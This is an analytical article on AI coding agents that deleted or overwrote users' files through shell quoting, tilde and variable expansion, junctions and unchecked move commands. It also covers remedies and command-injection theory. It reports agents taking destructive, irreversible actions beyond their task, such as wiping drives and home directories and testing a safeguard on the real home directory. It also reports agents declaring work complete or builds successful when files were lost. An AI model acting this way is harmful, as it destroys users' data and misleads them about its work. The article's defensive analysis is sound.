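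Accounts of the incident often cite a "path parsing error", a phrase that comes largely from the agent's review of its own logs after the user asked what had happened. A model can produce a plausible explanation of a failure whether or not it has found the cause, so this is weaker evidence than a stored command with its output. The reported command also fits a parsing error less well than the Cursor cases do. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) gives it as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The misread backslash in the Cursor cases has no drive letter, so if the agent did write `d:\`, it had the wrong target before any shell was involved.

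A second Antigravity user lost most of a C: drive on 21 July 2026, after telling the agent to delete the working folders from that session. In *CRITICAL BUG*, the user quotes an apology in which the agent gives its command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which matches the Cursor pattern exactly. But the apology is the model's summary and doesn't show the text the agent first sent to the shell, so either a shell or the agent could have produced the bare backslash.

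### Written rules as a remedy

On 19 March 2026, OpenAI merged pull request 15207 into the public code of Codex on GitHub. The change, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands* (iceweasel-oai, 2026), adds two safety rules to the descriptions of the tools the model uses to run commands on Windows. The model reads these descriptions when it decides how to call a tool.

The first rule begins, "Do not compose destructive filesystem commands across shells." The model must not list paths in PowerShell and then pass them to `cmd /c` to delete or move. It should stay in one shell and prefer PowerShell's own commands, such as `Remove-Item`, with the `-LiteralPath` option. Under the second rule, before any recursive deletion or move, the model must verify that the resolved absolute paths are within the workspace or a folder the user named.

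The advice about shells is well aimed because it is to write a command that needs no nested quotation marks. Getting the nesting right takes knowledge of two parsers and how text passes between them. A model that followed the advice would not have written any of the `cmd /c` commands quoted above. There is also some reason to think that a reminder could help. In June, right after the deletion, the Cursor agent wrote in its reasoning that `rmdir` had removed the root of C: because of a quotation problem, so the model could recognise the fault, though it did so only after seeing the result.

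Checking the path is less useful against this fault. If the agent in July had checked its target first, it would have found `d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect`, which was correct. The wrong target appeared only when PowerShell parsed the finished command. A path check protects the user only if no other program reinterprets the path before the deletion.

Agents often turn to `cmd /c` after PowerShell's own command has failed. *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor* describes an early example, from a version of the editor built in October 2025. The agent tried `Remove-Item` on a folder whose path contained square brackets, concluded that deletion wasn't working, and two attempts later ran the nested `rmdir`. The user lost an F: drive. The title names `Remove-Item` as the possible cause, but the last command has the same quoting as the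 ones from June and July. In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, the agent also switched to cmd.exe when `Remove-Item` failed. The user thinks `Remove-Item` can fail when a file is in use. A rule to prefer PowerShell's command gives little guidance for when that command has just failed, which is when a model is most likely to look for another way.

The deletions continued after March, in Cursor and probably in Antigravity. The July deletion involved Grok 4.5 and the later loss of 80 GB involved Grok 4.6, so the fault isn't limited to one company's models. Each harness that lets a model write PowerShell on Windows needs its own safeguard against it. The later cases don't show that OpenAI's rules failed, because those products use different harnesses and nothing indicates that their models received the same instructions. The pull request also doesn't report how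 often models follow the rules.

Cursor staff told the users in June and July that they knew of the pattern and were tracking it, but gave no date for a fix. In the meantime, they recommended manual approval for destructive commands. They also suggested that the user in June write a rule telling the agent not to delete recursively, which is again advice to a model. They said Cursor's built-in protection against file deletion mainly caught `rm`, so it would often miss `rmdir`.

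The user who reported the `qa,comma` case had argued that safeguards in a prompt are fragile and that Codex should have the rules built in. Written rules make the nested command less likely, and OpenAI could add them quickly, but a model that fails to follow them once in a long session can still empty a drive. After the July deletion, Aleksey_Nm instead wrote a small program that Cursor runs before each shell command. It blocks a recursive deletion if the target is a drive root or if a backslash comes before the closing quotation mark. The second check was based on a mistaken diagnosis, but it would have stopped the July command because the escaped quotation mark at the end of the path looks the same as a trailing backslash followed by a closing quotation mark.

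## Paths, wildcards and variables that name more than was meant

The Windows deletions happened because two shells treated a backslash differently. On Linux and macOS, a single shell working as documented can do the same damage, because it replaces short notations with other text before starting a program. A tilde becomes the user's home directory, which holds their documents and settings, and an asterisk becomes a list of files. An agent that meant the character itself, or expected a different replacement, can delete more than it intended.

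Bash expands tildes and variables before it splits the results into words, and then it expands wildcards. According to an older edition of GNU's Bash manual, only splitting, wildcards and a shorthand with braces normally change the number of words. So a tilde or a variable can make an argument name the wrong thing, while splitting and wildcards can add arguments that the writer never typed.

### A folder named "~"

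Bash expands a tilde only at the start of a word and outside quotation marks. A passage from its manual, which someone posted to a Fedora Linux mailing list in the 2004 thread *delete ~ directory*, gives the rule: if no user name follows the tilde, Bash replaces it with the value of the variable `HOME`. This makes it easy to create a folder named `~` by accident:

```
dir="~/cache"
mkdir -p "$dir"
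```

The quotation marks in the first line keep the tilde literal, and the shell doesn't expand tildes in a variable's value. `mkdir` therefore creates a folder named `~` in the working directory and puts `cache` inside it.

Claude Code once created a folder named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell read `~` as shorthand for the user's home directory rather than as the folder's name, so `rm` deleted the home directory instead. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, which promotes the company's own sandboxes, describes the case from GitHub issue 12637 of 28 November 2025, but doesn't explain how the folder came about. The agent's intention is unusually clear because it was removing something it had made itself.

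People make this mistake too. In the 2004 thread, Beridze (2004) had created a folder named `~` from a Java program and wanted to remove it safely. Dalloz (2004) recommended `rm -rf -- ~`, believing that `--` would make the shell take the tilde literally. Stone (2004) replied that this would delete the home directory, because Bash expands the tilde before `rm` runs and `--` affects only `rm`. It tells `rm` that no more options follow, which helps with a file named `-f`. Dalloz tested the advice, withdrew it and called it a "brain bug".

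Other people in the thread suggested forms that work. If the folder is in `/home/ana/project` and the shell starts there, `rm` receives these targets:

| Command | Target that `rm` receives |
|---|---|
| `rm -r ~` | `/home/ana` |
| `rm -r -- ~` | `/home/ana` |
| `rm -r "~"` or `rm -r \~` | `~` |
| `rm -r ./~` | `./~` |
| `rm -r /home/ana/project/~` | `/home/ana/project/~` |

Wampler (2004) suggested `./~` or `~/~`, the second of which suited Beridze because that folder was directly inside the home directory. Vian (2004) preferred the full path. Agents' commands often pass through more than one shell, which gives the last two forms in the table an advantage. The first shell removes the quotation marks from a quoted tilde, so a second shell may receive a bare tilde and expand it. In `./~` the tilde isn't at the start of the word, so no shell expands it.

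Green (2004) advised listing the target with `ls -dl \~` before deleting it. Beridze did something similar, then removed the contents piece by piece and ran `rm -ir \~`, which asks for confirmation. An agent can also list the target first, but the confirmation prompt depends on someone being there to answer it.

### The command that ended in "~/"

On 8 December 2025, a Mac user reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted their home directory. They had asked it to clean up packages in an old repository, and it ran:

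```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

In the post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, Claude reads the log as showing that Claude Code had "accidentally included" the last argument. Willison (2025) also quotes this explanation, which describes the text of the command but not what the agent meant by it.

The shell always expands an unquoted `~/` to the home directory, so whether the command was ambiguous depends on what the agent intended. The repository may have contained a folder named `~`, as in issue 12637, in which case the agent made the same mistake again. The slash after each name would fit that explanation, because listings often mark folders with one. Or the agent may have cut short a longer path, such as one to a cache in the home directory. It may even have decided that the clean-up included the home directory. In these last two cases, the shell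 would have correctly carried out a wrong argument or a bad plan.

Docker lists several guesses, including that the agent copied a pattern from its training data, and concludes that the reason is unknown. It doesn't consider a folder named `~` as a possible explanation, although it describes one in the same article. A listing of the repository from before the deletion would be the best evidence. A record of an earlier command that created such a folder, or the reasoning the model wrote just before the call, would also help. The deletion may have destroyed this evidence, since the home directory also contains Claude Code's own data.

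The case doesn't prove that the interface was at fault. Still, a harness that ran `rm` directly, without a shell, would have passed on `~/` unchanged. `rm` would then have deleted a folder named `~` in the repository, or found nothing. The home directory would have survived whether the agent meant such a folder or added a stray argument.

### Variables with no value, or the wrong one

Double quotes prevent splitting and wildcard matching, but the shell still replaces variables inside them. A variable that has no value disappears and leaves the rest of the word. If `dir` is empty, `rm -rf "$dir"` does nothing, but `rm -rf "$dir/"*` becomes `rm -rf "/"*`, which deletes everything under the root that the user has permission to delete.

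In January 2015, a bug in Steam for Linux, the program that installs and runs games from Valve's online shop, deleted at least one user's personal files, including those on an external drive. The program's start-up script changed into its own folder and stored the location in a variable, `STEAMROOT`. If the script couldn't change into the folder, for example because the user had moved it, the variable stayed empty. A later step, `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, then tried to delete everything under the root directory instead of the contents of Steam's folder. A comment above that line read "Scary!", so the programmer had evidently seen some danger.

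A misspelt variable can also make a command delete more than was meant. In the 2006 Fedora discussion *rm -rf $Home (was GNOME hangs)*, kwan points out that the shell sets `HOME` but not `Home`, so another user's command, as written, would have deleted everything under `/`.

Claude Code made a more complicated version of the mistake on 19 July 2026, at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reports that the agent wanted to empty some cache folders. Shortened to the parts that matter, its command was:

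```
find tmp -name "*ache*" -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;
```

The agent's command was meant to make `find` start a second shell for each matching folder and pass that shell the folder's name as `$1`. But the second shell's command was in double quotes, so the first shell replaced `$1` before `find` started. The first shell had no value for `$1`, so the second one received `rm -rf ""/*`. Single quotes around the inner command would have kept `$1` intact until the second shell read it. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites.

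A variable can also have a perfectly good value that isn't the one the agent expects. In July 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while working in Codex. Willison (2026) quotes the explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. Most often, the model tries to change `HOME` so that it points to a temporary directory, and then mistakenly deletes the real `$HOME`. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't include the commands, but it is easy to see how this could happen:

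```
HOME=/tmp/test ./run-checks
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

In the first line, the new value applies only to `run-checks`, so the second line uses the old value and deletes the user's home directory. Setting the variable for the whole shell wouldn't help if the harness starts a new shell for the next call. A separate variable for the temporary folder would avoid the problem, because `rm -rf "$testdir"` deletes nothing if the variable is unset.

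The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a probable case of this. On 10 July, a subagent working for the investor Matt Shumer reportedly "misexpanded" `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. The reported command contains no variable. Either the shell had already replaced `$HOME` in the version Shumer saw, or the model worked out the path itself and got it wrong. In the second case, the shell ran the command as written, and the mistake was a wrong argument.

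### One space too many

The shell splits the value of an unquoted variable into words. In November 2001, some Mac users lost the contents of a drive this way when they installed iTunes 2. To remove the old version, the installer's script put the path of the chosen drive into an `rm -rf` command without quotation marks. For a drive named "Backup 2", `rm` received `/Volumes/Backup` as one argument and the rest of the path as another. If the user also had a drive named "Backup", `rm` deleted its contents. Apple replaced the installer within days.

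A space in the command itself takes effect even earlier, when the shell first reads the line. In 2011, the installation script of Bumblebee, a program for Linux laptops with two graphics chips, contained this line:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

The space after `/usr` was a typing error. The script ran with administrator rights and deleted `/usr`, where Linux keeps most of its programs. A Fedora user had lost a home directory in 2007 to a similar misplaced space, in `rm -fr ./ mydir`.

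Quotation marks around the variable would have prevented the iTunes losses. They would have helped with Bumblebee only if the programmer had noticed the space, and then the programmer would have removed it instead.

### Wildcards

The shell expands wildcards after it splits the command into words, so a matching name that contains a space stays in one piece. In the project folder from the first example, `rm -r old*` correctly removes `old notes`. With a space before the asterisk, `rm -r old *` removes everything in the folder except hidden files.

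The shell replaces a wildcard with the matching file names, which `rm` receives as ordinary text. After the 2007 loss, someone on the list suggested keeping a file named `-i` in the home directory as protection. *Bonehead Move* (Boutilier, 2007) explains that `rm -fr *` then picks up the file's name, treats it as an option and asks before each deletion. This wouldn't have saved the home directory, since `rm -fr ./ mydir` contains no wildcard, but it shows that a file name can change what a command does. Here `--` does help, because no file name can act as an option in `rm -fr -- *`. The same is true of `rm -fr ./*`.

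The most dangerous pattern is `/*`, because the shell replaces it with the names of all the folders directly under the root. An early Claude Code case, GitHub issue 10077, probably involved this pattern. Docker dates the issue to 21 October 2025 and attributes it to Mike Wolak, a developer who used Ubuntu inside Windows. The agent ran `rm -rf` from the root, and the log filled with thousands of "Permission denied" messages about folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`. Wolak, who had not turned off Claude Code's permission checks, lost every file his account owned.

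Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* gives the same month for this issue but describes a different accident. In its account, the agent ran `rm -rf ~/` on a Mac while cleaning up a repository, which sounds like the December case. If Docker reports the error messages correctly, a tilde can't be the explanation, because `rm -rf ~/` stays inside the home directory and would not have tried to delete `/bin`.

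### What root protection and ShellCheck catch

Since 2006, the GNU version of `rm`, which most Linux systems use, has refused to delete `/` recursively unless the user adds `--no-preserve-root`, as Ctrl.blog does in a demonstration. This protection existed before the Bumblebee and Steam bugs but stopped neither. Bumblebee's script named `/usr`, not `/`. In Steam's case, the shell expanded `/*` into `/bin`, `/home` and so on before running `rm`, so `/` itself wasn't among the arguments.

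ShellCheck is a free program that reads a shell script without running it and warns about likely mistakes. Because it reads each command before the shell expands variables and wildcards, it catches mistakes that a check of the expanded command would miss. For a line like Steam's, it recommends writing `"${STEAMROOT:?}/"*`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. It also warns about deletions of system folders and about variables without quotation marks.

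| Case | Would root protection stop it? | Would ShellCheck warn? |
|---|---|---|
| iTunes 2 (2001) | No | Yes, missing quotation marks |
| Bumblebee (2011) | No | Yes, system folder |
| Steam (2015) | No | Yes, possibly empty variable |
| Claude Code, `rm -rf ~` (2025) | No | No |
| Claude Code, `~/` as last argument (2025) | No | No |
| Mythic Society (2026) | No | No |
| GPT-5.6, `$HOME` (2026) | No | No |

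ShellCheck does well on the older bugs partly because its developers knew about some of them. It doesn't flag a tilde, which people use in correct commands all the time. In the Mythic Society case, the deletion was inside a quoted string, which ShellCheck doesn't analyse as a command. Programmers run ShellCheck on scripts they save and reuse, but an agent writes most commands once and runs them immediately, so the harness would have to do the checking.

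The shell setting `set -u` would have prevented the Mythic Society's loss. It makes the shell stop with an error when a command uses a variable that was never set, and `$1` had never been set. The setting ignores variables that are set but empty, so it would not have helped with Steam. The `:?` check would have, because it also rejects empty variables. Neither would have protected users from GPT-5.6's mistake, because `HOME` was set to a real folder.

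### Paths that lead outside the project

A symbolic link can redirect a deletion without changing the text of the path. Suppose `cache` in Ana's project is a symbolic link to `/home/ana`. The command `rm -r cache` removes only the link. But with `rm -r cache/*`, the shell follows the link to find matching names and passes paths such as `cache/Documents` to `rm`. The operating system follows the link again, so `rm` deletes the real documents.

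Windows also has junctions, which are folder entries that redirect to another folder. A deletion program that doesn't recognise a junction treats it as an ordinary folder and deletes the contents of the folder it points to. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, cites GitHub issue 36339 as a case where `rm -rf` followed junctions and deleted the user's whole profile. The page promotes yurukusa's own tool for blocking such commands.

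TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a developer's report in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent had instructions to change only a test copy, and attributes the loss to a junction. If the copy contained a junction to the original, a path that began with the copy's name could still lead to the real files, and the agent could delete them while following its instructions.

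Mounted drives can also carry a deletion further than intended. The Mythic Society ran Linux inside Windows through WSL2, which makes the Windows drives available as folders under `/mnt`, and the deletion removed files from both C: and D:. WSL's handling of permissions is a more likely explanation than the administrator rights that The CyberSec Guru blames. The full command started the second shell with `sudo -u www-data`, which runs a program under the web server's restricted account. Slight Future explains that WSL makes up Linux permissions for Windows files, and by default these let every Linux account delete them. The `--one-file-system` option of `rm` skips folders on other drives and would probably have spared the Windows files.

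Guarding against links can also cause accidental deletion. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude how to clear old files from `/tmp`. During a review, the model identified a risk that a link in `/tmp` could direct a deletion to files elsewhere. According to Guillemot's *Bad news* (2026), it then wrote a "safe" script meant to delete only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete the home directory. The restriction failed, which Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes to a "variable collision". Trying to delete a disposable folder outside `/tmp` would have tested the restriction just as well.

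An agent can find out where a path leads with `realpath`, which follows every link in the path and prints the final location. It doesn't show links deeper inside the folder, such as a junction in a test copy, so the agent also has to search the folder's contents for links before it uses a program that might follow them.

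## Commands whose effect depends on conditions the agent has not checked

`realpath` shows where a path leads, but the effect of some commands also depends on what is there. On Linux, `mv a.txt archive` moves `a.txt` into `archive` if that is a folder. If `archive` doesn't exist, the command renames `a.txt` to `archive`, and if `archive` is a file, the command replaces it. Every program parses the text the same way in each case, as with the Debian script that failed only on btrfs. An agent that writes such a command assumes something about what is on the disk, and that assumption may come from an earlier command that didn't work.

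### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to another folder, called `anuraag_xyz project`. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent recognised that it couldn't rename its own working directory. It tried to create the new folder with `mkdir` and then ran:

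```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots stand for the parent folder. In Gupta's explanation, `mkdir` had failed and the agent hadn't noticed. `move` therefore treated `anuraag_xyz project` as a new file name and gave it to every file in turn, so that each file overwrote the one before. With three files, that would go as follows:

| Step | Left in the original folder | Contents of `anuraag_xyz project` |
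|---|---|---|
| Start | `a.txt`, `b.txt`, `c.txt` | Does not exist |
| Move `a.txt` | `b.txt`, `c.txt` | Text of `a.txt` |
| Move `b.txt` | `c.txt` | Text of `b.txt` |
| Move `c.txt` | Nothing | Text of `c.txt` |

If the destination folder had existed, all three files would now be safe inside it. The original folder ends up empty either way, but Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that the agent listed that folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete. Listing the destination would have exposed the mistake. However, the agent told Gupta that it could only see files inside the project directory, so by its own account it could move files to a place it couldn't inspect.

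When Gupta asked for the files back, the agent tried to retrieve them from a folder that didn't exist. Vanlightly concludes that an agent that is wrong about what is on the disk shouldn't be trusted to repair the damage, because it would base its repairs on the same errors.

### Does `move` overwrite files this way?

Readers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, doubted the explanation. Gupta has deleted his post, but frontpage, a site that copies the forum, still has the discussion, which quotes his warning that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

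Tasmania Green (2025), in *From being moved to being renamed*, posted a Windows 11 session in which a person tried to move a document from the Pictures folder to `desktop`. Pictures contained no folder of that name, so `move` renamed the document to `desktop` and reported "1 file(s) moved". Gupta was right about this behaviour, but the Microsoft page on `move` that he cited doesn't describe what happens if the target folder is missing.

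The evidence for overwriting is much weaker. *MOVE Notes*, a copy of the help text from MS-DOS, the predecessor of Windows, says that trying to give several files one name with `move` produces the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". One Hacker News reader reported that the agent's command stops with the same error. Another insisted that Windows creates the missing folder. These two accounts conflict, but the files would not have overwritten each other in either case.

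The overwriting could happen if the files were moved one at a time. JP Software, which makes a replacement for cmd.exe, says in its manual that its version of `move` detects the error when it receives the files as one list rather than as a series of single names. In cmd.exe, a further obstacle is that `move` prompts before overwriting a file, but according to Microsoft, it skips the prompt in a batch script or if the `COPYCMD` setting turns it off.

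In PowerShell, `move` is a short name for a different command. Microsoft's *Move-Item* covers the case of a missing folder directly: the first file takes the folder's name, and the command then shows an error because a file of that name already exists. Overwriting requires the `-Force` option. The outcome for the three files therefore depends on the shell and on how the agent divides up the work:

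| Command, with the folder missing | `a.txt` | `b.txt` | `c.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe, one `move *` (if it stops with the error) | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| cmd.exe, three `move` commands in a batch script | Lost | Lost | Renamed |
| PowerShell, one `Move-Item *` | Renamed | Stays | Stays |
| Linux, one `mv *` | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a purported record of the full PowerShell conversation. The record doesn't settle which row applies, because a harness started from PowerShell can still run its commands in cmd.exe. One Hacker News reader also pointed out that Gupta's explanation implies a leftover file named after the missing folder, but the output Gupta posted shows none.

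The agent continued without confirming that the folder existed, and Gupta could not find his files afterwards. How they disappeared is unknown. It is also unclear whether `mkdir` failed, or why; one reader suspected that Gemini CLI had blocked it from creating a folder outside the project. The case is good evidence that an agent can act on an unchecked belief, but it reveals little about `move`. The commands in the second row of the table are still a real hazard, because an agent that loops over files produces exactly that series.

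### Commands that empty their own input

Sometimes a command changes the very condition it depends on. In 2026, an Antigravity agent was restructuring firmware, the software built into a device, and used a line of Python to edit many files at once. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, gives an equivalent of the line:

```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
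```

The line is meant to read the file, transform the text and write the result back. But Python evaluates it from left to right, so `open(path, "w")` runs first and empties an existing file as soon as it opens. `open(path, "r").read()` then returns an empty string, and Python transforms that and saves the result.

The command damaged about 54 source files and reduced many of them to a single newline character. Git, the version control program that tracked the project, showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the rewrite and did not test the damaged files. Antigravity's undo function did nothing and gave no error. _Z11 restored the files from the last commit, the most recent version saved in Git, and lost all work done since then.

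Someone replied on the forum that the problem could not be reproduced and asked for the prompt and the version, so it is unclear how often Antigravity writes such a line. But the line's effect is certain because Python's order of evaluation is fixed.

Shells have the same trap:

```
sort notes.txt > notes.txt
```

In `sort notes.txt > notes.txt`, the `>` sends the output of `sort` to `notes.txt`. Bash empties the file when it sets up this redirection, before it starts `sort`, so `sort` reads an empty file. `sort -o notes.txt notes.txt` avoids this because it reads all the input before it opens the output file. Bash's `noclobber` setting would also block the faulty command, since it prevents `>` from overwriting an existing file, but it has no effect on files that a Python program opens.

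_Z11 calls for writing the edited text to a temporary file and then renaming that file over the original. The left-to-right order then does no harm, because the file Python empties first is the temporary one, and the original stays complete until the new version is ready. If the transformation itself is wrong, the rename will still replace good text with bad, so _Z11 also calls for the agent to stop when many source files suddenly shrink.

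### Two meanings of `git checkout`

Git had a command whose two meanings differed even more than moving and renaming. Suppose an agent wants to work on a branch, a separate line of development, called `notes`:

```
git checkout notes
```

The command `git checkout notes` switches to the branch `notes` if it exists, and refuses if switching would overwrite uncommitted changes. If there is no such branch but the project contains a tracked folder called `notes`, Git treats the name as a path. It then replaces every changed file in the folder with the version last added to Git and keeps no copy of the discarded edits. So if an earlier command to create the branch failed, the checkout can destroy edits instead of switching branches, much as a missing destination folder can turn a move into a rename.

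Git can detect some of these clashes. It stops with an error if the name matches both a local file and a branch that exists only on the server. But if the name matches only a folder, Git cannot detect that the writer meant a branch.

Git 2.23, released in August 2019, added `git switch` for changing branches and `git restore` for restoring files. Nguyễn Thái Ngọc Duy, who developed them, explained that `git checkout`, which handles both jobs, did too many things, which confused many users and sometimes led even experienced ones to make mistakes. If there is no branch called `notes`, `git switch notes` fails and leaves the user's edits unchanged.

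`git restore notes` discards edits without asking for confirmation, just as `git checkout notes` can. But it has only one meaning, so a person or program reviewing it can tell, without knowing which branches exist, that it discards edits. Git kept `checkout` to accommodate existing scripts and habits, and models have learned from a great deal of text written before 2019, so an agent will probably keep using the old command unless something discourages it.

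### Output that fits more than one outcome

After running a command that changes the disk, the agent also depends on the output to work out what changed. If two different outcomes could produce the same output, the agent has to guess which one occurred, and its next command is based on that guess.

The shortest form of output is the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero conventionally means success. In MS-DOS, `move` returned 0 if it moved the files and 1 if there was an error with any of them. Gupta thought the many error codes of `mkdir` might have confused the agent, but as a Hacker News reader replied, programs normally need to check only whether the code is zero.

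Even an exit code of zero doesn't show that the program did what the writer wanted. Tasmania Green's session printed a success message for a rename that the user hadn't intended, and the user found out only by looking in both folders. By default, `Move-Item` and `rm` print nothing when they succeed. The harness can also lose information. Programmers in the frontpage discussion describe coding agents that didn't learn whether a command had failed, or received output cut so short that it was useless.

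When Cursor's agent emptied most of a D: drive in July 2026, the output contained evidence of the damage. *[Windows] Agent Shell* records a marker, `TMP_STILL_EXISTS`, and an exit code of 32, which on Windows means that another process is using a file. Taken alone, those two signals fit the failed cleanup that the agent assumed, because the temporary folder was still there and in use.

The error lines suggested that the command was deleting far more than the temporary folder, because they named paths outside it, such as `\Program Files\cursor`. Because of the quiet option, `rmdir` listed only the failed deletions, so it looked as if the command had deleted nothing. The agent in the June case recognised the damage from similar output, so a model can draw the right conclusion, but not reliably.

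Aleksey_Nm, who reported the July deletion, asked for Cursor to abort any recursive deletion as soon as an error message includes a path outside the target. This would not have saved every file, but the timing suggests it could have saved some. About 12 seconds after the command began, Cursor's log recorded that a folder the editor was watching had been deleted. The command ran for another 29 seconds.

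### Conditions, separate commands and fuller results

The most direct remedy is to write the condition into the command, so that the command fails if the agent's belief is wrong. Adding a backslash after the target's name makes `move` require the target to be a folder. When a Hacker News reader tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it could not find the path and had moved no files. On Linux, `mv -t archive a.txt b.txt` also requires `archive` to be a folder. The `--no-clobber` option protects less. It stops `mv` from overwriting a file, but if the folder is missing, `mv` can still rename the first file by mistake.

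The agent can also make one command depend on another:

```
mkdir archive && mv a.txt b.txt archive/
```

With `&&`, the shell runs the second command only if the first exits with status zero. If `archive` already exists, `mkdir archive` fails and nothing moves, which is inconvenient but harmless. Checking for the folder in a separate tool call is less safe, because a user or another agent may change something between the check and the command.

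As the same Hacker News reader pointed out, nothing guarantees that the model will write the extra character these forms need. The character is also risky on Windows when a path needs quotation marks, as `anuraag_xyz project` does because it contains a space. The safer path would then end in a backslash followed by a quotation mark, which many Windows programs parse as an escaped quotation mark.

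Separate commands build the protection into the tool, so it doesn't depend on the model taking a precaution each time. MS-DOS had a command just for renaming, `ren`, from its first version. When Microsoft added `move` years later, it let `move` rename files too. If `move` had only moved files, a missing destination folder would always have caused an error. Splitting commands would not fix the Antigravity line, though, because reading and writing a file were already separate operations there and the fault was in their order.

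A fuller result helps after the first mistake. `Move-Item` has an option, `-PassThru`, that returns the moved item, and with `-v` the Linux command prints the old and new path of each file. If `archive` is missing, the two versions of that line differ visibly:

```
renamed 'a.txt' -> 'archive/a.txt'
renamed 'a.txt' -> 'archive'
```

An agent that moves files in separate calls can stop after misnaming only one file if it sees the second line. If it puts all the moves into one script, it sees the results only after the script finishes. The Antigravity agent rewrote the 54 files in one command, so even a perfect report of the changes would have come too late to save the uncommitted work.

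## What the history of command injection shows about mixing data with commands

The space in a folder's name changed the structure of the unquoted command `rm -r old notes`, so it deleted the wrong folder. Programmers know this kind of fault from command injection. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) traces injection flaws back to the 1950s, when people played tones into telephone lines to control the network. The line carried both speech and control signals, so the equipment treated a caller's tone as a genuine control signal. Most later research also deals with attackers, but its remedies work just as well when the data is an ordinary folder name.

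### A rule about the parse tree

In 2006, Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave the first formal definition of command injection for websites. A website typically builds a database query by joining constant strings, which the programmer wrote, with text from the user. Under their definition, the finished query is an injection attack if it meets two conditions:

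1. The whole query is valid, so it has a parse tree.
2. For at least one piece of inserted text, no permitted node of the tree covers exactly that text.

The programmer decides which kinds of node to permit, such as numbers or text values. Su and Wassermann wrote the definition for SQL, the usual language for database queries, but they also apply it to shell commands. Suppose a program joins the constant `rm -r` to a folder name and permits the name to be only a single word:

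```
With quotation marks        Without quotation marks

command                     command
  word: rm                    word: rm
  word: -r                    word: -r
  word: "old notes"           word: old
                              word: notes
```

The name fills one word if it is in quotation marks and two if it isn't, so the unquoted command breaks the rule even without an attacker. Su and Wassermann motivate the rule with a malicious user who wants to escape the programmer's constraints, but both conditions concern only the text, so they also apply to accidents.

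Data that accidentally changes a command is more likely to cause an error in SQL than in the shell. If a program puts the surname O'Brien between single quotation marks in a query, the apostrophe ends the text early. The rest usually isn't valid SQL, so the database returns an error. The shell accepts almost any series of words as a command, so a name with a stray space still produces a valid command, and the shell runs it.

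Su and Wassermann turned their definition into a program called SQLCHECK. It puts a random marker before and after each piece of user input, and the markers stay with the text as the website builds the query. SQLCHECK then parses the query with a modified grammar in which a pair of markers can enclose only a permitted unit. If the parse succeeds, it removes the markers and passes the query to the database. Su and Wassermann tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. For each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries. It took about 3 milliseconds per query.

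Checking the parse tree doesn't catch every problem. In *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, Ray and Ligatti argue that earlier definitions miss some attacks and flag some harmless input. They propose checking whether the program uses the inserted text only as values, which need no further evaluation. In `rm -rf ~`, the folder name `~` passes a test based on the tree because it fills exactly one word. It fails Ray and Ligatti's test because the shell still has to evaluate the tilde, which it replaces with the path to the home directory.

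### Shell injection and argument injection

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types, has separate entries for two kinds of command injection. In shell command injection, CWE-78, the inserted text contains a character with a special meaning to the shell, so part of the text becomes a separate command. Even an ordinary name can cause this. If a program inserts the folder name `R&D` into a delete command without quotation marks, Bash treats `&` as the end of the command, so it deletes a folder called `R`, if there is one, and tries to run a program called `D`.

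In argument injection, which MITRE catalogs as *CWE-88*, the inserted text changes the arguments of the intended program. The entry covers text that splits into extra arguments, as `old notes` does, and also a name that the program receives in one piece but treats as an option.

MITRE illustrates this with a script that lists a file whose name the user supplies. The script accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so no name can start a second command or lead to another folder. But a name can still begin with a hyphen, in which case `ls` treats it as an option and may list every subfolder as well. MITRE suggests requiring the first character to be a letter or digit, putting `--` before the name, or replacing the call to `ls` with the programming language's own functions.

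### Programs that work correctly and still do damage

Poll divides input flaws into processing flaws and forwarding flaws. In a processing flaw, the program that receives the input has a bug, such as a parser that writes past the end of its memory. In a forwarding flaw, one program passes input to another, which parses it correctly but in a way the first program's developers didn't intend. Command injection is a forwarding flaw because the database or shell works as designed.

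Most of the accidental deletions look like forwarding flaws. Bash split `old notes` at the space, as its manual specifies, and in the Cursor deletions PowerShell and cmd.exe each followed their own rules, so fixing bugs in these programs would not have saved the files. Poll notes that LangSec research has concentrated on processing flaws, and that the list of errors by Momot and colleagues leaves out many causes of forwarding flaws. One of these is the use of plain strings for everything, because a string's type doesn't show whether it holds a name, a path or a command.

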